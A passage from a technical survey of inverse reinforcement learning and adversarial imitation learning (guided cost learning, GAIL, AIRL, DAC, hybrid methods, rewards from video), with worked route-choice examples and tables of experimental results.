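With the earlier log of five trips on B, five on C and none on A, the cost of time grew without limit, because each extra unit lowered the loss by 3 − 2.3 = 0.7.

The pool now also includes the ten demonstrations. The other drivers choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, while this driver's probabilities, estimated from the demonstrations, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Since each group supplies ten trips, the mixture is the average of the two distributions.

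| Route | Logged trips | Demonstrations | Mixture probability | Trips ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 0.45 | 15.6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 23.3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 24.0 |

The pool now contains trips that take only 2 units of time. When the cost of time is high, these trips dominate the estimate of $Z$, so raising that cost by another unit increases the loss by about 2.3 − 2 = 0.3. The loss has a minimum, at a cost of 2.38 for time and 0.72 for tolls, compared with 1.95 and 0.69 from the full list of routes. The time cost is too high because the log happens to have no trips on A, where two would be typical. With two trips on A and four on each of the other routes, the last column would be 20 in every row and the fit would be exact.

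The same remedy works for any cost function, including a network. Let $z_{\min}$ be the smallest factor $z$ among the demonstrations, and let $M$ now count the whole pool. The estimate of $Z$ is at least the demonstrations' own contribution, and the log of an average is never below the average of the logs, so

$$L(\theta) \ge \log\frac{z_{\min} N}{M}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training cannot push the loss towards minus infinity. The cost may still be wrong for trajectories outside the pool.

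### Keeping the network's cost smooth

Penalizing large weights is a weak restriction on a network, because some parameters affect the cost far more than others. Finn and colleagues instead penalize the way the cost changes along a trajectory. Their first regularizer is

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[(c_\theta(s_{t+1}) - c_\theta(s_t)) - (c_\theta(s_t) - c_\theta(s_{t-1}))\big]^2,$$

which is zero if the cost changes at a constant rate. Costs of 10, 8 and 6 on successive steps incur no penalty, while 10, 9.9 and 0 incur a penalty of 96. A policy search can follow the first sequence downhill, but the second gives it almost no guidance until the last step.

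The second regularizer applies to the demonstrations and is meant for tasks that consist of reaching a goal:

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_\theta(s_t) - c_\theta(s_{t-1}) - 1)\big]^2.$$

Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, but the printed formula penalizes only rises of more than 1, so it discourages sharp increases without requiring a decrease. The assumption behind it suits placing a dish in a rack, but not a task such as stirring, which has no final position to approach.

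In simulation, the first regularizer improved results in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The second helped in three settings. The researchers also initialized the network as an identity function, so that training began with a simple quadratic cost, and kept the penalty on motor torque fixed. These additions make the method less general than its use of a neural network suggests. Gleave and Toyer consider the regularizers, the network design and the mixture with the expert's distribution necessary for the method to work in practice.

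### Three simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL on steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. They generated 20 to 40 demonstrations per task with policies trained on a known cost. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the older methods neural network costs too. The networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters.

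Guided cost learning could learn harder tasks than the two older methods. Giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the new samples came from the same distribution as the old ones. The sample counts also left out the further trials the older methods used to train a policy after learning the cost, so the comparison, if anything, favoured them.

### Dishes and almonds

The robot tests used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost function that the researchers wrote by hand for this task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, and could locate the target cup only through features that a separate network had learned from camera images.

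People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the arm. The paper's appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the dish task and 30 for pouring, although its main text gives a range of 25 to 30. Every algorithm started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration. On the robot, the paper compared guided cost learning only with relative entropy IRL, the better of the two older methods in simulation.

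| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy from training | Guided cost learning, new policy for the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, network | 0% (100 trials) | 100% (90 trials) | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% (150 and 150) | 84.7% (75 and 130) | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic | 0% (150) | 0% (120) | |

The pairs of trial counts are for two positions of the target cup. For pouring, the percentage is the average share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, so 84.7% means about 13 almonds, not success on 85% of attempts. The quadratic cost is linear in the squares and products of the raw measurements, so its failure is some evidence that this task needs a more flexible cost function.

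Each trial lasted five seconds, so 90 trials amount to seven and a half minutes of motion, plus the time to reset the plate. This is very little for reinforcement learning on a robot, but that total excludes any trials needed to train a new policy after the cost function was learned.

The last column matters if the aim is to obtain a reward. The dish cost worked for new positions of the target slot. The pouring cost transferred much less well, and a new policy trained on it got only about five of the 15 almonds into the cup. Running the whole algorithm again for each cup position did work for pouring, but it took 75 to 130 trials. Finn and colleagues suggest that the network learns which differences matter from trials with a new position, and that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is a reasonable way to learn a skill, but it gives up the main advantage of inferring a reward,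 which is reusing it in new situations.

"Guided Cost Learning" also does not report how the starting controller performed by itself on the robot. That controller was a simple imitation of the demonstrations, so the results don't show how much IRL improved on imitation.

### What remains without new trials

Guided cost learning doesn't need a dynamics model from the user, since it fits local approximations of the dynamics itself. But every iteration needs new trials, on a robot or in a simulator, to estimate the partition function and update those approximations. So although the method can start from recorded demonstrations, it can't run on recordings alone.

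If the trials stop, the sampling distribution stops changing. The policy can't improve much either, because the local dynamics are reliable only near the recorded trajectories. The method then just fits a network to the demonstrations and a fixed pool of samples. Relative entropy IRL with a uniform baseline and trajectories of equal length weights its samples in the same way, apart from a constant that cancels. Under those conditions, guided cost learning without new trials is the same as relative entropy IRL with a nonlinear reward.

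The robot experiments come close to testing this, because Finn and colleagues gave relative entropy IRL the same kind of network and the same regularizers. Although it had more samples for learning the cost than guided cost learning did, it failed completely on the dish task and moved 10% of the almonds. It might do better with a more varied log, since the samples here came from a controller that stayed near the average demonstration. But it could also use new trials to train a policy on the finished cost, which a user with only logs could not do.

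A fourth route shows why the trials matter even after the demonstrations have joined the pool. Suppose route D takes 1 unit of time and has no toll, but the driver avoids it because it floods, and no logged driver uses it either. Under the fitted costs of 2.38 and 0.72, D's total cost is 3.1 units lower than A's, so the model makes D 22 times as likely. Guided cost learning would soon send its policy along D. That trip would enter the pool, and the next update would make D less attractive because the driver never takes it. With a frozen pool, the mistake would remain until someone followed the learned policy onto the flooded road.

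A neural network is especially prone to this kind of error. A linear cost applies what it has learned about time and tolls to new routes, correctly or not, but a flexible network can assign low costs to states far from any sample without changing the likelihood.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, also object to sampling only around the demonstration, but they use a planner instead of trials. In each iteration, an optimal control solver computes one new trajectory for the current cost. The algorithm accepts a change in the cost only if it brings that trajectory closer to the demonstration in features or cost. On three maps with one, four and five obstacles, the algorithm converged in six, two and two iterations respectively, keeping only the latest trajectory. Path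 integral IRL started with 20 noisy variations of the demonstration and did not learn to avoid the obstacles.

This saves many samples, but the solver needs a model of the dynamics and the cost is again linear. The same solver also generated the demonstrations, using known cost weights, which makes them easier to learn from than a person's. The method's requirements are closer to those of Aghasadeghi and Bretl's 2011 work than to those of guided cost learning.

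Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the neural network but change the loss so that it can be updated after each demonstration. They replace the estimate of $\log Z$ with an upper bound, and after dropping constants they minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_\theta(\xi_i) - c_\theta(\xi_i')\big],$$

where $\xi_i'$ is a new trajectory from the current policy. Every sample now counts equally. The gradient therefore agrees with the original one in expectation only if the policy already follows the distribution that the current cost implies. The bound can also be loose. If costs vary by up to 20 between trajectories and the sampling probabilities are equal, it can exceed the sampled loss by as much as 18.6. Ghanem and colleagues nevertheless found it effective in their experiments.

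They compared the two methods on four simulated control tasks, scoring each by its average reward over the whole of training, scaled so that the expert's reward is 1. This measure favours fast learning as well as a good final result. The new method scored 0.80 against 0.69 on a hopping robot, and 0.68 against 0.25 on driving an underpowered car up a hill. They replaced the 2016 policy update with a different controller in both methods, so the scores are not for guided cost learning as Finn and colleagues ran it.

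Ghanem and colleagues call earlier deep IRL methods, including guided cost learning, offline because they process demonstrations and samples in batches instead of one at a time. A method that is offline in this sense can still need new trials after every batch. Their own method also draws a new trajectory for each demonstration, so neither it nor guided cost learning can learn from logs alone.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which learns rewards for language models, notes that its approach, unlike guided cost learning, avoids estimating the partition function. It trains a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's responses from the model's, and derives the reward from this classifier. The two approaches are closely related, since *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves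 that a sample-based form of maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to training a policy against a particular kind of discriminator.

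## 2016 onward: generative adversarial imitation learning and its demand for trials

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier instead of inferring a reward first. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned why a learner that only has to act like the expert should need a reward. IRL that runs reinforcement learning in its inner loop takes a lot of computation, and researchers often judge the result by the policy anyway. GAIL needs few demonstrations, no hand-made features and no model of the dynamics, but it needs millions of simulator steps.

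### From a cost to an occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL and allow any cost function $c(s,a)$. A convex penalty $\psi(c)$ keeps such a flexible function from overfitting. The IRL step looks for a cost under which the expert does better than other policies:

$$\max_c \Big[ \min_\pi \big( -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] \big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)] - \psi(c) \Big],$$

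where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy's choices. A reinforcement learning step then finds the best policy for that cost. The derivation merges the two steps into one problem:

1. Describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted: $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$. The policy's average total cost is then $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so choosing one amounts to choosing the other.
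2. The quantity in the IRL problem becomes $-H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} (\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c - \psi(c)$. It is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the maximum over costs and the minimum over policies can trade places.
3. Maximize over the cost first. This leaves $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_c \big[\sum_{s,a} (\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c - \psi(c)\big]$, which depends only on the two occupancy measures.
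4. The policy that IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce is therefore the solution of
$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

The cost function no longer appears, and the learner only has to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's. The penalty $\psi$ determines how the method measures closeness. With a constant $\psi$, the two measures must match exactly, which is useless with a few demonstrations because the learner could never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit. If $\psi$ is zero for linear costs with weights of length at most 1 and infinite for all others, the method measures the distance between feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's method does.

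GAIL uses a third penalty, which allows any negative cost and adapts to the demonstrations. It gives

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_D \sum_{s,a} \big[\rho_E \log(1 - D) + \rho_\pi \log D\big].$$

The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Many later papers define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the expert. The best discriminator is $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$. Apart from a constant, its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are identical.

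This is the same game as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each iteration of GAIL has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Improve the discriminator on these trajectories and the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy, with $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which uses the new trajectories to estimate how to change the policy and limits the size of the change. Neither update uses the transition probabilities, so GAIL is model-free. But both need samples from the current policy, which changes in every iteration, so every iteration needs new trials.

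### The three routes, and the missing reward

Suppose the learner starts by choosing among the driver's three routes uniformly.

| Route | Expert's share | Learner's share | Best $D$ | Cost $\log D$ | $D$ at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −1.13 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.47 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.77 | −0.26 | 0.5 |

Route A has the lowest cost, so the policy update makes it more likely. If the learner switched directly to the lowest-cost policy, it would take A every time. The best $D$ would then be 0.59 for A and zero for B and C, and the next update would drive the learner away from A. Small policy steps help avoid such swings.

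Once the learner chooses the routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, no classifier can tell its trips from the driver's. $D$ is then 0.5 everywhere and every route gets the same score, −0.69, so all policies are equally good when the discriminator is used as a reward. It therefore cannot predict what the driver would do if A's toll rose to 3. An earlier discriminator would not solve this, because it describes how the driver differed from one half-trained learner. This is why Osa and colleagues did not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

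### Recovering a reward from the discriminator

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* describes a discriminator that does contain a reward. The discriminator receives the probability $q(\xi)$ with which the learner produces a trajectory, and has to learn only a function $f$:

$$D(\xi) = \frac{q(\xi)}{e^{f(\xi)} + q(\xi)}.$$

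At convergence $D$ is still 0.5, but this now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the expert's probability. For routes A, B and C, $f$ is $\ln 0.7$, $\ln 0.2$ and $\ln 0.1$. If $f$ is a weighted sum of time and toll plus a constant, the weights are −1.946 and −0.693, the same as in maximum entropy IRL. The constant is 4.23, which is $-\log Z$, so training the classifier also estimates the partition function.

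*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) appears to be the first paper to implement this design. The design failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks, because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories easily overfits. The paper's own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies single steps and replaces $q(\xi)$ with $\pi(a \mid s)$. At the optimum, $f(s,a)$ is then the expert's advantage function, the value of taking an action minus the value of the state.

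The advantage is a valid reward under the dynamics the learner trained in, but it depends on those dynamics. In a variant of an example by Fu and colleagues, an agent at a junction can press one of two buttons. The first takes it to a good room and the second to a bad one, and both rooms lead back to the junction. The original reward gives the agent 1 for leaving the good room and −1 for leaving the bad one. A second reward, which gives 1 for pressing the first button and −1 for pressing the second, produces the same behaviour. But if the buttons swap destinations, an agent with the second reward keeps pressing the first button and receives −1 every round under the original reward.

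The two rewards differ by a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Adding such a term never changes the best policy, whatever the dynamics, so demonstrations from one environment cannot reveal whether it is there. AIRL tries to separate it out by giving $f$ the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward to keep and $h$ absorbs the shaping. If training reaches the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under three conditions:

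- The true reward depends only on the state, which rules out a cost for effort or for turning.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The dynamics are "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every pair of states.

The rooms fail the last condition because no state leads to both the junction and a room. Adding an option to stay put in every state would fix this.

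In small random problems with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics did little better than chance. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, against 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's original policy scored −59 on the damaged robot.

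Restricting the reward to states lowers AIRL's performance when the environment stays the same. On a running task called HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. AIRL needs as many fresh trials as GAIL because it also runs the current policy in every iteration and used the same TRPO updates.

### Four demonstrations and 25 million steps

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 17 controls walk. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each expert trajectory. The table shows the scores (higher is better) with the fewest demonstrations they tried for each task. The last column is the number of training iterations times the steps in each.

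| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 1.5 million |
| Acrobot | 1 | −131 | −77 | −75 | 1.5 million |
| Mountain Car | 1 | −137 | −102 | −99 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
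| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |

GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, while cloning still fell short with 25. Those four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, and GAIL took 25 million simulator steps, or 125,000 per pair. A robot making 20 decisions a second would need two weeks of continuous motion to take that many steps. Guided cost learning had needed only minutes of motion for the dish task, though it started from a rough imitation of the demonstrations.

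Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as many trials as TRPO had needed to train the experts with the true reward function. The demonstrations replaced that function, but they did not shorten the search for a policy.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantages cloning, because the learners received only a thinned sample of each trajectory. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) copied this set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, keeping every twentieth step, and noted that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full trajectories. Even with thinned data, cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm that has to touch a target.

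Ho and Ermon also tested how a linear reward affects performance by running Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's cost classes with the same policy network and number of trials as GAIL. Both nearly matched the expert on Hopper. On HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, they scored 734 and 1,008 respectively, and on Ant they did worse than random actions. Since the number of trials was equal, most of the difference from GAIL probably comes from which cost functions each method could represent.

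### Reusing old trials

TRPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's trajectories, so GAIL discards each batch after one round of updates. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced TRPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm that learns the value of actions from single transitions, whichever policy produced them. Their method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), stores every transition in a replay buffer. Both the discriminator and the policy learn from random samples of this buffer, and the latest discriminator recalculates the reward each time a transition is sampled.

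DAC reduced the number of trials by a factor of about 10 on average. With four demonstrations per task, it outperformed GAIL on every standard benchmark task when both had a million steps.

The buffer contains trips by all the earlier policies, so the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past learners. Importance weights could correct for this, but they are hard to estimate and can vary a lot, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without them. Leaving them out introduces an error. For example, if half the buffer comes from the uniform learner and half from a learner that already matches the driver, the best discriminator gives 0.42 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.68 for C, which still pushes the learner towards A, past the driver's 70%. As new trips arrive, the uniform ones become a smaller share of the buffer and the error shrinks.

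That correction depends on new trips, so an off-policy method is not necessarily an offline one. If the trips stop after the first uniform batch, the discriminator stays at 0.32, 0.63 and 0.77. With no entropy term, the best policy under these costs takes A every time, which is too often, and there is no new batch to correct it. With the entropy term at full weight, the learner takes A 52% of the time, which is also wrong.

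In longer tasks, TD3 also has to estimate the value of actions that the log may not contain, and only a new trial would correct an overestimate. Replay lets a method learn more from each trial, but learning without new trials requires a different objective, such as that of ValueDICE or inverse soft Q-learning.

### A reward for staying alive

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of GAIL's success had little to do with imitation. Since $D$ is below 1, the reward $-\log D$ is always positive, so a policy can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, they fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every state and action. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioral cloning.

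The same bias does harm on tasks that the expert finishes quickly. In one example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while the learner returns to the first state once before finishing. The best discriminator then gives a reward of 0.69 for moving to the second state, 1.10 for moving to the goal and nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns a total of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the learner is rewarded for continuing to loop.

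DAC adds an artificial state after the end of every episode and learns a reward for it too. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to finish early or keep going. In a task where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the usual GAIL reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while DAC learned the task.

### What helped in 500,000 training runs

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices on ten tasks, using 11 thinned demonstrations per task. Off-policy algorithms needed far fewer trials than PPO, a nearly on-policy successor to TRPO. The three off-policy algorithms performed about equally well, and in most tasks, never deleting anything from the replay buffer worked best.

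Ho and Ermon had expected a cloned starting policy to speed up GAIL considerably, but in the ablation study it helped very little in most tasks. The policy started well but quickly got worse, because its first updates relied on a discriminator and a value network with random parameters.

Results from artificial experts did not carry over well to human demonstrations. With demonstrations from trained policies, the AIRL form of the reward worked best, and giving the discriminator the expert's actions usually helped. With human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, GAIL's form was better, and the discriminator did better without the actions. Orsini and colleagues caution that two tasks are too few to generalize from, but most benchmark results for these methods come from artificial experts.

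Their scores also depend on tuning. They are roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations, chosen using the true reward. A user with no reward function would need another way to choose, and each configuration needs its own training run, so tuning could use up a large share of the trials that replay saves.

### Starting from the expert's states

Replay reduces waste, but the learner still has to find good behaviour by exploring. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this can take a number of trials exponential in the length of the task. If every action leads to a new branch of a tree and only one final branch carries a reward, the learner may have to try every final branch. With two possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion of them.

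The demonstrations already show which states are worth visiting. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner in states taken from them. One of their algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states from the last step of the demonstrations and learns the final action, then moves one step earlier and learns that action with the later ones fixed. Each stage is a one-step decision, which explains the paper's title, but the learner still runs trials to see how each choice turns out. The number of trials per stage is at most of order

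$$\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{|\Pi||F|}{\delta}$$

for $T$ steps, $|A|$ actions, error $\epsilon$, failure probability $\delta$, and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and $|F|$ candidate rewards. For two actions and 40 steps, $T^3|A|^2$ is 256,000.

In return, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task length, as it does for cloning, because the learner gets little practice in the states its own mistakes lead to. The practical version, FILTER, therefore starts some trials from expert states and others from ordinary starting states. With 25 demonstrations and random disturbances to the learner's actions, it learned faster than an improved form of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks.

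FILTER has to be able to set the environment to any state in a demonstration, such as a robot partway through a fall. Most simulators allow this, but Swamy and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

### Hybrid training

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for resets in the real environment. They observe that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards the discriminator proposes, rather than find the best policy for each one, so it can avoid exploring states the expert never visits. Their model-free method, HyPE, fits its value estimates to a mixture of the learner's transitions and the expert's. Their model-based method, HyPER, fits a model of the dynamics to the same mixture and trains the policy inside it. Because the model is a program, HyPER can reset it to any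 expert state.

On simulated walking and running tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER both approached the expert's performance faster than the alternatives did. HyPE ran for a million steps and HyPER for only 150,000.

The harder test was steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. FILTER and the other interactive baselines scored zero. HyPE did better but couldn't match cloning, which uses no trials, unless it could also reset the simulator to expert states. Without such resets, HyPER beat cloning, and it needed only about a tenth as many trials to match cloning as HyPE did with resets. So on this task, cloning from the demonstrations alone worked better than most methods that also used a simulator.

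These results seem to conflict with the ablation study, in which adding expert data to the policy's training helped very little and sometimes hurt. Orsini and colleagues suspected that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and rewards them too highly. They used 11 thinned demonstrations, compared with 64 here, which may explain part of the difference. They also argued that expert data help most when rewards are sparse, and none of their tasks required exploring a maze.

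Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER if the simulator can start from any state, HyPER if the dynamics are easy to model, and HyPE otherwise. In a related approach, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses deliberately low value estimates to discourage the learner from leaving the states the expert visits.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best theoretical results now also use a learned model. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) prove that when demonstrations are limited, the number of trials their algorithm needs is within logarithmic factors of the fewest possible in the worst case. In experiments, a practical version was at least as sample-efficient as existing methods.

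Off-policy methods have continued to improve. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) reports expert-level walking on a simulated two-legged robot after 200,000 steps. The expert itself had trained for 5 million steps, so on this one task imitation needed far fewer trials than learning from the reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) pretrains the reward along with the policy to reduce trials. This addresses the problem Orsini and colleagues found, in which a randomly initialized discriminator spoiled a cloned policy.

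The original GAIL is now used mainly as a baseline, and often a weak one. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), GAIL trained unstably and rarely succeeded on most of the tasks. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body control, still includes GAIL with PPO as the policy optimizer. The benchmark also includes adversarial motion priors, a 2021 method in which a GAIL-style discriminator rewards the style of movement and the user supplies a separate reward for the task.

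*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports that GAIL played a table game badly even though the discriminator's accuracy suggested a close imitation of the expert. In the game, a peg strikes a ball. The discriminator was right only 55 to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected in theory for a perfect imitation. It scored single moments without any history, so it could miss differences in how the play unfolded. It had still learned something useful, because its score for expert-like play fell steadily as the peg got further from the ball, and distance to the ball was also a term in the hand-written reward used to train the expert.

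## 2016 onward: rewards learned from video and visual features

Guided cost learning and GAIL learn from the expert's recorded states, and usually from the actions too, but a phone video of a person opening a door doesn't contain joint angles or motor commands. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) learned rewards from about a dozen such videos per task. They took the features from an existing image network, so learning the reward required no trials, but training a robot on the reward took 110 trials.

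### From videos to a reward

The method has five steps:

1. Run every frame through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record its activations from the middle layers upwards. This gives 1,453,824 numbers per frame. The network itself does not change.
2. Split each video into stages. The user chooses how many. The program tries the possible boundaries and keeps those that make the frames within each stage most alike, measured by the average standard deviation of their features. For three stages, a 40-frame video has 741 possible pairs of boundaries.
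3. Select 32 features for each stage. After rescaling the features, the program gives feature $i$ the score
$$5\,|\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-| - (\sigma_i^+ + \sigma_i^-),$$
where $\mu_i^+$ and $\sigma_i^+$ are its mean and standard deviation over frames in the stage, and $\mu_i^-$ and $\sigma_i^-$ are the same for all other frames. The best features have clearly different values inside and outside the stage and vary little within each group.
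4. Fit a separate Gaussian, or bell curve, to each selected feature over the frames in the stage. The stage's reward for a new frame $s$ is the average log density, which apart from a constant is
$$R_g(s) = -\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i} \frac{(s_i - \mu_i^+)^2}{2(\sigma_i^+)^2}.$$
5. Add up the stage rewards. The first stage counts for nothing, because the robot starts there, and each later stage has twice the weight of the one before. A robot therefore gains more by moving on than by staying in an early stage.

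This is a linear reward in the selected features and their squares, but nobody has to design the features by hand.

### Maximum entropy IRL with the dynamics assumed away

Sermanet and colleagues derive the fourth step from maximum entropy IRL, but avoid its sum over all the trajectories that the dynamics allow. They make two assumptions: every sequence of feature values is feasible, and each feature at each time step is independent of all the others. With $R_i$ as the reward for feature $i$, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ then splits into one factor per feature and time step:

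$$P(\xi) = \prod_t \prod_i \frac{e^{R_i(s_{it})}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \int e^{R_i(x)}\,dx.$$

If $R_i(x) = -(x-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$, each factor is a Gaussian and $Z_i = \sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}$. The most likely values of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature in the demonstrations. The full method uses a different Gaussian for each stage.

Video frames are not independent, since a door cannot be shut in one frame and wide open in the next. Image features are not independent either, since many change together when the door moves. Sermanet and colleagues assume both kinds of independence anyway, accepting the bias because a simple model is less likely to overfit a dozen videos. With 32 features, each stage needs only 64 fitted numbers. In a two-stage pouring test, accuracy was good with 32 to 64 features but fell to zero with more than 8,192, probably because the model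 counted near-duplicate features as separate evidence.

### A route that does not exist

The driver's ten trips show what the assumptions cost. Treat each trip as a single frame with two features, time and toll. Their means are 2.3 and 0.8, and their variances are 0.21 and 0.16. Leaving out constants, the log of the Gaussian is

$$R = -\frac{(\text{time} - 2.3)^2}{0.42} - \frac{(\text{toll} - 0.8)^2}{0.32}.$$

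| Route | Time, toll | Driver's trips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 7 | −0.34 |
| B | 3, 0 | 2 | −3.17 |
| C | 3, 1 | 1 | −1.29 |
| No such route | 2.3, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D (floods) | 1, 0 | 0 | −6.02 |

The Gaussian correctly ranks route A best of the three real choices, but it ranks C above B, although the driver chose B twice as often. B and C take the same time, and C scores higher because eight of the ten trips included a toll. Seven of those eight were on A, where the driver paid the toll for a faster journey. A model that included the set of available routes could account for this, as the maximum entropy fit did when it gave tolls a cost of 0.69.

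The feasibility assumption alone can cause this mistake. If the reward were linear but the model assumed that the driver could also have taken a fast route without a toll, maximum entropy would give tolls a weight of $+\ln 4 = 1.386$, as if the driver liked paying them.

The shape of the Gaussian causes a separate problem. Its reward is highest at the average of the demonstrations, so the model would rank a route with a time of 2.3 and a toll of 0.8 highest, although nobody has driven such a route. It also ranks D last, which happens to be right because D floods, but a dry road with the same time and toll would get the same low reward.

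A reward that peaks at typical values makes more sense for opening a door, since a frame that looks like the end of the demonstrations usually shows the door open. It is less suitable for tasks where going beyond the demonstrations would be better.

### Doors, pouring and 110 robot trials

Sermanet and colleagues tested the method on opening doors and pouring liquid into a glass, and learned the pouring reward from 11 videos. They compared the stages the method found with stages marked by a person. The score for a stage is the number of frames that both the method and the person assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The table shows scores for stage discovery on the training videos and for the learned rewards on new videos.

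| Task | Discovery, random boundaries | Discovery, method | Reward, random | Reward, 32 features | Reward, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, 2 stages | 52.5% | 76.1% | 33.6% | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Door, 3 stages | 55.4% | 66.9% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
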